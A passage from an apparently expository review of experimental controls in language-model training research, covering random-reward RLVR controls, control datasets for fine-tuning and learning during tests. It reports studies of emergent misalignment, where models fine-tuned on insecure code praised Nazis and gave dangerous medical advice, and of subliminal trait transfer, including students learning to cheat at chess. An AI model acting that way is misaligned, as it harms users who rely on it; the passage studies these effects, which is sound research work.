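Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python code, though it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the total score by about ten points, to 59.5%.

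Shao and colleagues also made the base model begin every answer with a sentence saying that it would use Python, which raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Strengthening a model's habits helps only if those habits lead to correct answers. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo2, for example, wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right only 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without it.

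Code explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, format rewards stopped helping, but incorrect labels raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. A reward for answers without obvious repetition also improved the Qwen-Math models.

Adding Latin filler text to the prompt also raised the base model's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. This supports the objection by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu that the paper's starting score was too low. Random rewards may have improved this model little more than an accidental change of prompt could.

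### The clipping explanation

If random pushes cancel out on average, something else must favour the model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues propose clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*),

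where "clip" replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit, and ε is 0.2 in these experiments. Once a token in a rewarded answer has gained 20% of its old probability, GRPO stops pushing it up. A token at 0.5 can therefore rise by 0.1, while one at 0.02 can rise by only 0.004. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the limit, which is impossible.

Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, but clipping removes some of these pushes. Above the upper limit, GRPO discards the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones, so the token's probability tends to fall. Below the lower limit, the opposite happens. Rare tokens soon reach the upper limit while very probable ones never do, so over many rounds probability should concentrate on what the model already tends to write.

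To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. On average, both the gain and the increase in code disappeared. But when they deleted the limit from the program, runs with different random seeds varied greatly, and some still reached high scores. The other two methods changed the batch sizes, which cut the number of weight updates to an eighth, so too little training may explain their flat results.

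In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied overtraining) argue that clipping did not cause the gains. They trained the same model with similar settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. By their calculation, the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is inconclusive because random pushes cancel out over time, while a steady bias adds up. In the simplest case, a bias one seventeenth the size of a typical push would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, pushes. The experiments are stronger evidence, since the score often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the model's output more predictable, but accuracy also rose in runs where the output became less predictable.

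### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 before. In a kind of partial-input baseline, they gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered 2.0% correctly.

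If spurious rewards only help a model recall memorised answers, they should not improve its performance on new problems. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, trained models on 700 of each kind and tested them on 300 others. With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the base model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers, performance collapsed.

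The comparison is less clean than it looks. Because the correct answers had many decimals, a model would almost never have earned a reward for an exact match. Wu and colleagues therefore used a graded reward,

*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|/|*b*|, 1),

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* the correct one. (They add a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 if the correct answer is 100. This reward carries more information than the usual 0 or 1. Long arithmetic also requires different skills from MATH-500, so random rewards may have failed because the model had no useful habit for them to strengthen.

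Wu and colleagues accept clipping as the mechanism, but their argument has a gap. They reason that a token with probability 0.5 rarely leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so clipping hardly affects it, while tokens in memorised answers, with probabilities around 0.85, keep becoming more likely. But clipping favours a token that starts at 0.85 only after its probability has fallen below 0.68, which should happen even less often than a token that starts at 0.5 leaving its range.

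In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the network. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect labels, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken the effect in Qwen by scaling particular neurons in the middle layers.

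These results are consistent with memorisation, but the study assumes part of its conclusion. It counts a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. That would include a question that the model solved by switching to Python.

Contamination does not easily explain another of Yan and colleagues' results. They found the largest changes under spurious rewards on MATH-500 and Minerva. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva question, it completed only 0.37% of the questions. The model could have remembered answers without the exact wording of the questions, but there is little direct evidence that it did. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found only a small gain, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that better formatting and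 eliciting latent abilities may explain this gain.

### Gains in other models

Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen-Math family. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but training became unstable around step 150 and the score dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping. A larger model, QwQ-32B, improved on AIME problems early in training, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed little meaningful improvement on them.

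R1-Distill-Llama-8B's gain on MATH-500 does not rule out memorisation, because the researchers report signs of contamination on that benchmark in both its base model and its teacher. They also note that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, gained less. This suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains, but not that they can occur without it.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If *n* of *G* answers are right, the expected damage is

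*n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*,

which measures how much of the push towards right answers random rewards lose. With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if fourteen are right. However, it is also 1.75 if only two are right. The formula also equals the whole push that true rewards would have given, so on average nothing is left. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, more of the damage comes from unrewarded right answers than from rewarded wrong ones. This may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

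Mao and colleagues provide better evidence that random rewards can improve a model's score even when it hasn't memorised the test questions. They took versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining and trained each on newly generated school arithmetic problems. An early version gained about half a point with either true or random rewards. The version from the end of the main pretraining stage started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points with true rewards and 4.3 with random ones. A version from shortly into mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused text, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

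That average came mostly from four of eight runs, which reached 59.0% to 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points in only three. OLMo-2 cannot have memorised these problems, but its mid-training may have included similar ones.

Mao and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the quality of its answers. They saved answers from two versions of the model, assigned random rewards to the answers, and trained both versions on each set.

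| Source of the answers | Average gain, end of main pretraining | Average gain, early mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Early mid-training | +2.9 | +13.7 |

In each row, both versions learned from the same answers and rewards, yet the later one gained more. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many answers are right, so it cannot account for this difference.

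Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. With only random tokens in the prompt, no run exceeded 23%. The model could therefore improve without real training questions, as long as the prompt indicated what kind of text to write. Because the instruction also specified the answer format, some of this gain may come from better formatting.

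### The algorithm and the random seed

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues dispute that random rewards consistently improve performance. They used random rewards to test training algorithms, reasoning that such rewards should leave performance unchanged on average, so an algorithm that changes it must have a bias of its own. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms that closely follow the mathematically correct update, left performance unchanged. GRPO and PPO, an older method that also uses clipping, changed it considerably. GRPO raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another.

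They found the same bias in a problem without a language model, where a program chooses between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option the program was more likely to choose at the start, and a simpler algorithm did not. This supports the idea that GRPO strengthens existing preferences, but doesn't show how much of the gain on MATH-500 came from this bias.

A single random-reward run is a poor control because results vary so much between runs. When Mao and colleagues trained the mid-training version on answers from the earlier version, the best of 16 runs reached 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. An evaluator who saw only the best run would greatly overestimate the effect of random rewards, since a typical run shows almost none.

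*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Memorisation probably explains part of the gain on MATH-500, but it cannot explain the results on newly generated problems. The idea that training strengthens existing habits explains more of the evidence, since recalling a memorised answer can be one such habit, but it does not yet predict which runs will improve.

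### Interpreting the control

When random rewards improve accuracy as much as true ones, the gain is not evidence that the model learned from the answer key. But when the gains differ, as they did by 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the difference does not measure what the key contributed. With random rewards, the model kept using more code, whereas with true rewards it used more at first and then less, as its answers without code became more accurate. The true rewards seem to have replaced some of the reliance on code that random rewards strengthened. If so, the two effects do not add, as subtraction assumes, and the difference may understate what the model learned from the key.

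If a model gains less from random rewards than from true ones, and the gap is larger than the variation between runs, then information about correctness made a difference. An OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage gained about 75 points more from true rewards than from random ones. Even this gain could be elicitation, since the model already answered correctly 2.5% of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes from simplified experiments that RLVR succeeds only if the base model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour.

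Evaluators can also use random rewards to test one part of a reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains coding agents with a pass/fail reward plus a bonus based on rankings of their attempts. The agents averaged 33.2% with this bonus and 31.0% without it. With random bonuses in the same range, they averaged 30.9%, and the share of tasks they solved at least once in three tries fell from 45.0% to 42.8%. Extra reward alone therefore does not explain the improvement, though a 2.2-point gain is small enough that it needs repeated runs to confirm it.

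If random rewards work in only one model family, a new training method tested in that family may look better than it is. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on several families, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both greatly improved Qwen models but often failed on other families. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several families and including spurious rewards as controls.

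The control has to use the same base model as the real run. If random rewards don't change Llama's performance, they may still change Qwen's, and even two versions of OLMo-2 responded differently. The length of training should match too. Lambert's Interconnects article notes that academic RLVR uses far less computing power than training at the leading laboratories, and he expects larger runs to teach models new behaviour. The 74% figure comes from a run of 300 steps and may not apply to much longer ones.

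## Control datasets for facts and traits taught by fine-tuning

Random rewards are a control for reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on written examples has no rewards to randomise, so an evaluator who wants a trained control has to change the examples. A control dataset matches the real one except for the content that is supposed to have taught the model a fact or a trait. The trained control is a second copy of the starting model, fine-tuned on this dataset.

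Many experiments of this kind start from an instruction-tuned model, which developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations, rather than from a base model. The untrained control is then that instruction-tuned model before the new fine-tuning.

### What to keep and what to remove

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on thousands of distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model then says that the unnamed city is Paris. The control dataset should contain the same questions in the same format, but with distances measured from another city, such as Tokyo, which are as easy to learn. Random distances fit no place on Earth, so a control model cannot learn to predict them, and its weights may change differently for that reason alone. If the copy trained on Paris distances answers "Paris" and the copy trained on Tokyo distances answers "Tokyo",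 the distances caused the difference. Perruchet and Reber found this crossover design elegant but laborious, though with a model it takes only one more training run.

Any other difference between the two datasets leaves another explanation open.

| Mismatch | What the result might show instead |
|---|---|
| Length | Longer answers gave the model more text to learn from, or taught it to write more |
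| Format | The model got used to the format of the test |
| Topic | Any text on the subject would have had the same effect |
| Training steps | More training of any kind would have changed the model |
| Author of the answers | The model copied the author's style |

The result of a control can depend on how many steps it is trained for. Training a model to write insecure code can also make its answers to unrelated questions hostile or dangerous. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 this way in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. In one run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still no worse than those of a control trained on secure code, but they got much worse afterwards. A control that stopped at step 8 might therefore look harmless whatever its data contained.

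### A city known only by its distances

The unnamed-city example comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which tests whether a model can infer a fact that no single training example states. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned model, on 25,225 statements about five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They replaced each city's name with a random number, such as "City 50337". The statements gave the hidden cities' distances or directions from known cities, nearly all at least 2,000 km away. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances.

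Ten fine-tuned models answered an open question about the city's name correctly 56% of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right option an average probability of 57%. The researchers then made three checks.

The baseline was GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning, tested on the same questions, because a model might pick Paris simply because it is the most famous option. This comparison works only for the multiple-choice questions, which had five options, so guessing would score 20%. The fine-tuned models consistently beat the untrained one. On open questions, the untrained model usually refused to name an unfamiliar city, so it would have scored near zero and been too easy to beat. A base model would probably have guessed, so this problem comes from starting with an instruction-tuned model.

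For open questions, they instead measured how often the fine-tuned model gave the target answer whatever the prompt. If it says "Paris" when asked about any of the five cities, its correct answer about City 50337 means nothing. Let P(*t* | *p*) be the probability of answer *t* when the prompt asks about city *p*. Averaged over the five cities, the baseline is

(1/25) Σₜ Σₚ P(*t* | *p*) ≤ 1/5,

because the probabilities of the answers to any one prompt add up to at most 1. A model that always says "Paris" scores 20% on average and has a baseline of 20%. The 56% is therefore at least 36 points above this baseline. Since the same model learned all five cities from equally long sets of statements, each city serves as a trained control for the others.

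The last check put up to 200 of the training statements into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it. If the model could work out the city from the prompt, a fine-tuned model might have memorised the statements and made the inference only during the test. GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline on any type of question, which suggests that the inference happened during training. The comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning used 5,045 statements per city, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 helped little or not at all. With the statements in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than fine-tuned models.

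These checks don't fully rule out that a model learned only the region and then named its most famous city. The researchers chose famous cities because the method failed with less famous ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, models answered "Istanbul", even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell Paris from London, so they had learned more than the continent, but the 56% figure probably would not hold for a small French town.

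Another task in *Connecting the Dots* used separately trained controls. Half of the models were trained on flips of coins with a bias of 0.7 and the other half on flips of coins with a bias of 0.8. When asked which bias was right, every model preferred 0.8. Without the comparison, the models trained on 0.8 would have seemed to have learned the bias, and the others would have seemed to have learned nothing. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred that answer more strongly, and this difference was enough to identify which bias 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on.

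GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models learned. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier work on a related skill, drawing conclusions from facts stated in training. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but models still had trouble combining several such facts. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. With 128 examples in the prompt, its average error was 5.59, slightly worse than the 5.46 reached by always giving the average output. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, the error was 1.05. The amounts of data used for prompting and fine-tuning were even less equal here than in the city experiment.

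### Insecure code and its two controls

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the safer estimate, because selecting questions after seeing the answers inflates the rate.

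To find out which part of the fine-tuning caused the change, Betley and colleagues built two control datasets.

| Control dataset | What stays the same | What changes | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | The users' coding requests | The code in the answers | Any fine-tuning on code causes misalignment |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The insecure code in the answers | The requests, which now ask for insecure code for a reason such as teaching | Learning to write insecure code is enough, whatever the reason |

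Neither control model became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that misalignment depends on the intention the code implies, since an assistant that gives a teacher the flawed examples she asked for has done nothing malicious.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the second control wrote insecure code about as often as the model trained on the original data, so learning less does not explain why the control stayed harmless.

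However, the second control may have learned the misalignment and tied it to requests like those in its training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1. Models trained on the legitimate requests almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the same questions came inside a message about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases, so the message alone did not cause the misalignment. For GPT-4o trained on the legitimate requests, the rate with this message was only 0.3%. So at least in GPT-4.1, a legitimate purpose limits where misalignment appears but does not fully prevent it. An evaluator should test a control in contexts that resemble its training as well as in neutral ones.

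Nadaf found a case where the second control gave the opposite ranking. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the control models, trained on insecure code for a legitimate purpose, did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. An evaluator who used only the starting model as a baseline would have reported emergent misalignment from insecure code.

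He then calculated how strongly the first training update pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed more strongly than the same code with a legitimate purpose for 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the average difference was only about 7%. An update on harmless chat pointed more closely in the misaligned direction than either code update. Most of this early push therefore does not depend on the intention behind the code.

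Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment as the difference between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code, because training on secure code also makes a model's answers somewhat worse. They had models complete 240 neutral sentences, which base models can also do, and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10. Only two of twelve open models, each with over 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference in both runs.

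Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. For the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference was 3.1 and 4.4 points in the two runs. For its base version, it was 1.3 and 2.3 points, and only the 2.3-point difference was significant. With Qwen3-30B, the base version showed a significant effect in one run and the instruction-tuned version in neither. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to worsen more, which may explain the DeepSeek result, since a score that starts low cannot fall as far.

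### Numbers from a teacher without the trait

Cloud and colleagues studied an effect they call subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything but numbers, then used the sequences to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction. After fine-tuning, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

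When a student model trained on a teacher's numbers comes to share the teacher's favourite animal, training on any numbers might have caused the change. To test this, researchers train a control student on numbers from a teacher without the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) uses this control for animals, actors and politicians, with 10,000 sequences per student. When the teacher admired Donald Trump, the Qwen2.5-7B student named him in about 78% of its answers, and the control student in about 0.06%. The control declined to name a politician in 20% to 25% of cases, more often than the other student, but greater willingness to answer could account for at most 25 points of the gap. However, students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often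 than the control did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

The numbers may also contain hints that any model could learn from, in which case a student built on a different model should pick up the trait too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński and colleagues combined both controls. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and fine-tuned students on its answers to unrelated instructions. They fine-tuned the control students on the original Qwen model's answers to the same instructions. The table shows how often each student counted correctly.

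| Student | Before training | Answers from the counting teacher | Answers from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (same model as the teacher) | 27.3% | 44.1% | 26.6% |
| Nemotron (different model) | 9.8% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

The Qwen control shows that training on ordinary instructions did not improve counting. The Nemotron result would mean little if Nemotron could not learn to count letters at all, so the researchers also trained it directly on the task. It reached 80.9%.

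A control teacher may need to be altered too. Dubiński and colleagues also steered a teacher towards cheating at chess by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. But altering a teacher in any way might make it produce numbers that damage a student's behaviour, and a control that uses an unaltered teacher cannot rule this out. The researchers therefore used teachers steered by random vectors of the same strength. Students of these teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

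*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an even more closely matched control. The researchers still instructed the teacher to love an animal but removed the one direction in its activations that carried the preference, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

A student whose teacher has a different trait is a riskier control. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often pick up traits related to their teacher's. If the control student's teacher has a similar preference, the control may show part of the effect, and subtracting its score would then understate what the tested student learned.

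#### Students that share less with their teacher

Later work found that some traits do transfer to students built on a different model from the teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

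*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the teacher and student models shared. It found subliminal learning in small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, so the effect does not require instruction tuning. The measure in the Pythia experiments was the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, this share was 97%, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

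A different starting model is therefore an imperfect control. The large drop in transfer is still evidence against a message that any model can read, but a small transfer does not show that the numbers contain meaningful hints. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia models, the random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. In earlier experiments with instruction-tuned models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers had removed most of the effect. Instruction tuning may explain the difference, but those models were also larger and the two manipulations differed.

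Training and test settings affect transfer here as much as they do for insecure code. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They trained one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained in place of the full model. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights, whereas Tang and colleagues did find some in Pythia. The real and control students should therefore have the same adapter size and system prompt, and a null result under one setting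 is weak evidence about another.

### A second model as the control for self-knowledge

If a model predicts its own behaviour well after training on examples of it, the examples may have taught it everything it needed. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models also have introspection, which it defines as access to facts about themselves that their training data does not reveal. Models had to predict details of their responses to given prompts, such as the second character. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%. This gain over the untrained model doesn't show introspection, since another model could have learned from the same examples.

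Binder and colleagues used a second model as the control. They trained GPT-4o on examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, in the same number and mix that Llama had received. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o is the stronger model, so general ability does not explain the gap. More data would probably not have closed it, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with Llama reaching only 36.6% accuracy.

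The two models still differ in more than whose behaviour they predict. Each question contains the original prompt, so Llama may begin to compute its usual response and read the second character from that. Binder and colleagues suggest this possible mechanism and count it as introspection. It fits their definition, but it is a much narrower ability than knowing one's own goals or beliefs.

In another experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, it was fine-tuned on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change that behaviour. These training examples included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often.

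The advantage did not appear on every task. Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer under pressure from a user. It was right 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5%.

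## Learning that happens during the test

The controls described so far assume that a model is in the same state at the start of every question. If it isn't, it may have learned something from the test itself. Test-time adaptation is any change in a system's behaviour that the test causes, through the system's context, memory or weights. Two examples can be enough to cause it. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) gave the base model Llama 3 70B the sums 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, and it completed 8 + 3 with 12, adding one to the correct total as the examples had.

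### How a test can teach

| Route | Which models | Sign of learning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Base and fine-tuned; base models often need them | The score rises with the number of examples | No examples, or the same examples with wrong labels |
| Earlier questions left in the context | Base and fine-tuned | Accuracy rises with a question's position and depends on the order | One question per fresh context; shuffled order |
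| Feedback on earlier answers | Mainly fine-tuned; for a base model, it works like more solved examples | Accuracy rises faster than without feedback | The same questions without feedback |
| Notes or other stored memory | Mainly fine-tuned, since the model has to follow instructions to keep notes | The gain disappears when the evaluator empties the memory | Memory off |
| Weight updates on test inputs | Base and fine-tuned | The gain disappears when the evaluator restores the old weights | Frozen weights; the same updates to a less trained model |

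A model can learn from a test without feedback, as the untrained listeners did in Rohrmeier's melody experiment. It can learn what the subject is and how the questions are worded from a list of earlier questions. Rising accuracy doesn't prove that it has learned, though, because the later questions may be easier. If the evaluator repeats the test in many random orders, each question comes early in some runs and late in others, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

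A base model may score at chance on a subject it has learned if every question gets a fresh context, because there are no earlier questions to show the answer format. The evaluator can avoid this by starting every context with the same few solved questions from another subject.

### A model that starts at chance

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its rules for sending customer requests to one of four departments. The test presents 50 new requests in one long context and shows the correct department after each answer. The model scores 72%. Guessing would average 25% with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the company concludes that fine-tuning taught the model the rules.

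An evaluator then repeats the test 200 times, each time in a new random order, and averages the results by position. Accuracy is 25% on the first request, rises by three points with each further request, reaches 85% on the 21st and stays there. The average over all 50 positions is

(20 × 53.5% + 30 × 85%)/50 = 72.4%,

where 53.5% is the average for the first 20 requests. The overall score hides the fact that the model started at chance. A single run would not have revealed this, because it contains only one first answer. With 200 first answers, the standard deviation from guessing is about three points. The evaluator also gives the model each request in its own fresh context, and it again scores 25%.

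These results are strong evidence against the claim that the model could apply the rules before the test, provided its answers were readable and it wasn't choosing the same department every time. Fine-tuning may still have helped. If the base model's accuracy rises in the same way over the same 200 orders, fine-tuning contributed nothing that this test can detect. If the base model stays at 25% throughout, fine-tuning may have made the model better at learning from feedback, or taught it the rules in a form it could use only after a few reminders. The evaluator can try to distinguish these explanations by inventing new rules for the same requests. A model that learns from feedback should improve about as fast as before, whereas one that only needed reminders should improve more slowly.

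### Examples with wrong labels

If a model learns a task from solved examples, it should do worse when their answers are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They put 16 solved examples in the prompt and replaced each answer with a random one. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

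Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the models what kind of text to expect, which labels to use and how to lay out an answer. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks during the test if learning means picking up which inputs go with which labels, but that they did if learning includes adjusting to the labels and format.

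The average drop is small, but some drops were larger. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases. Even with correct labels, some models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets, so random labels could not lower their scores much.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the strict conclusion. They added examples until the context was full and measured the probability a model gave to the right label, which can fall even when its top prediction stays the same. Where a model did better than guessing with correctly labelled examples, random labels almost always lowered that probability. Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model they tested, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed much of the effect because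 they used only 16 examples and mostly smaller models.

The researchers' most convincing experiment used private messages between two of them. The models had to identify the author of each message, and no pretraining data could have contained the answers. With examples in the prompt, Llama 2 models scored significantly above guessing. On a familiar task, such as judging whether a review is positive, a model can ignore the examples and still be right. A task with answers the model can't already know is therefore a better test of learning from examples than a familiar task with wrong labels.

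An evaluator can also flip the labels consistently, so that every positive review in the prompt is marked negative and vice versa. If there are two labels, a model that follows the examples will then score below 50% against the original answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found this in large models, while small ones barely changed their answers. It concludes that models gain the ability to override earlier associations as they get larger. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion parameters could learn flipped answers on tasks about information supplied in the prompt. Size seems to matter less when a model has weaker associations to override.

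Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran the flipped-label test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Over eight tasks, the model averaged 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. The labels therefore affected its answers, but on the two sentiment tasks it scored 47% to 48% with flipped labels, so it had neither kept the old meanings nor fully adopted the new ones. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this adds no evidence because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

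Fine-tuning can change the result of a flipped-label test. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction-tuned models could not follow flipped labels on any dataset. After further fine-tuning that made them treat labels as arbitrary symbols, they could follow flipped labels on some datasets. A model that ignores flipped labels may therefore be able to learn from examples but rely instead on what the label words usually mean.

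The evaluator should also use the same number of examples for each label. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) gave six base models eight examples with the same label, such as "cat", and tested the models on items whose right answer was the other label. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels in the examples were balanced. Even one example with the other label raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0% to 42%. On a test with equal numbers of both answers, a model that always repeats the label it has seen would score 50%.

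Shuffling the correct labels among the examples avoids this problem because it leaves the frequency of each label unchanged. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) balances the labels in its examples wherever possible, so that a gain can't come merely from a change in how often a model gives each answer.

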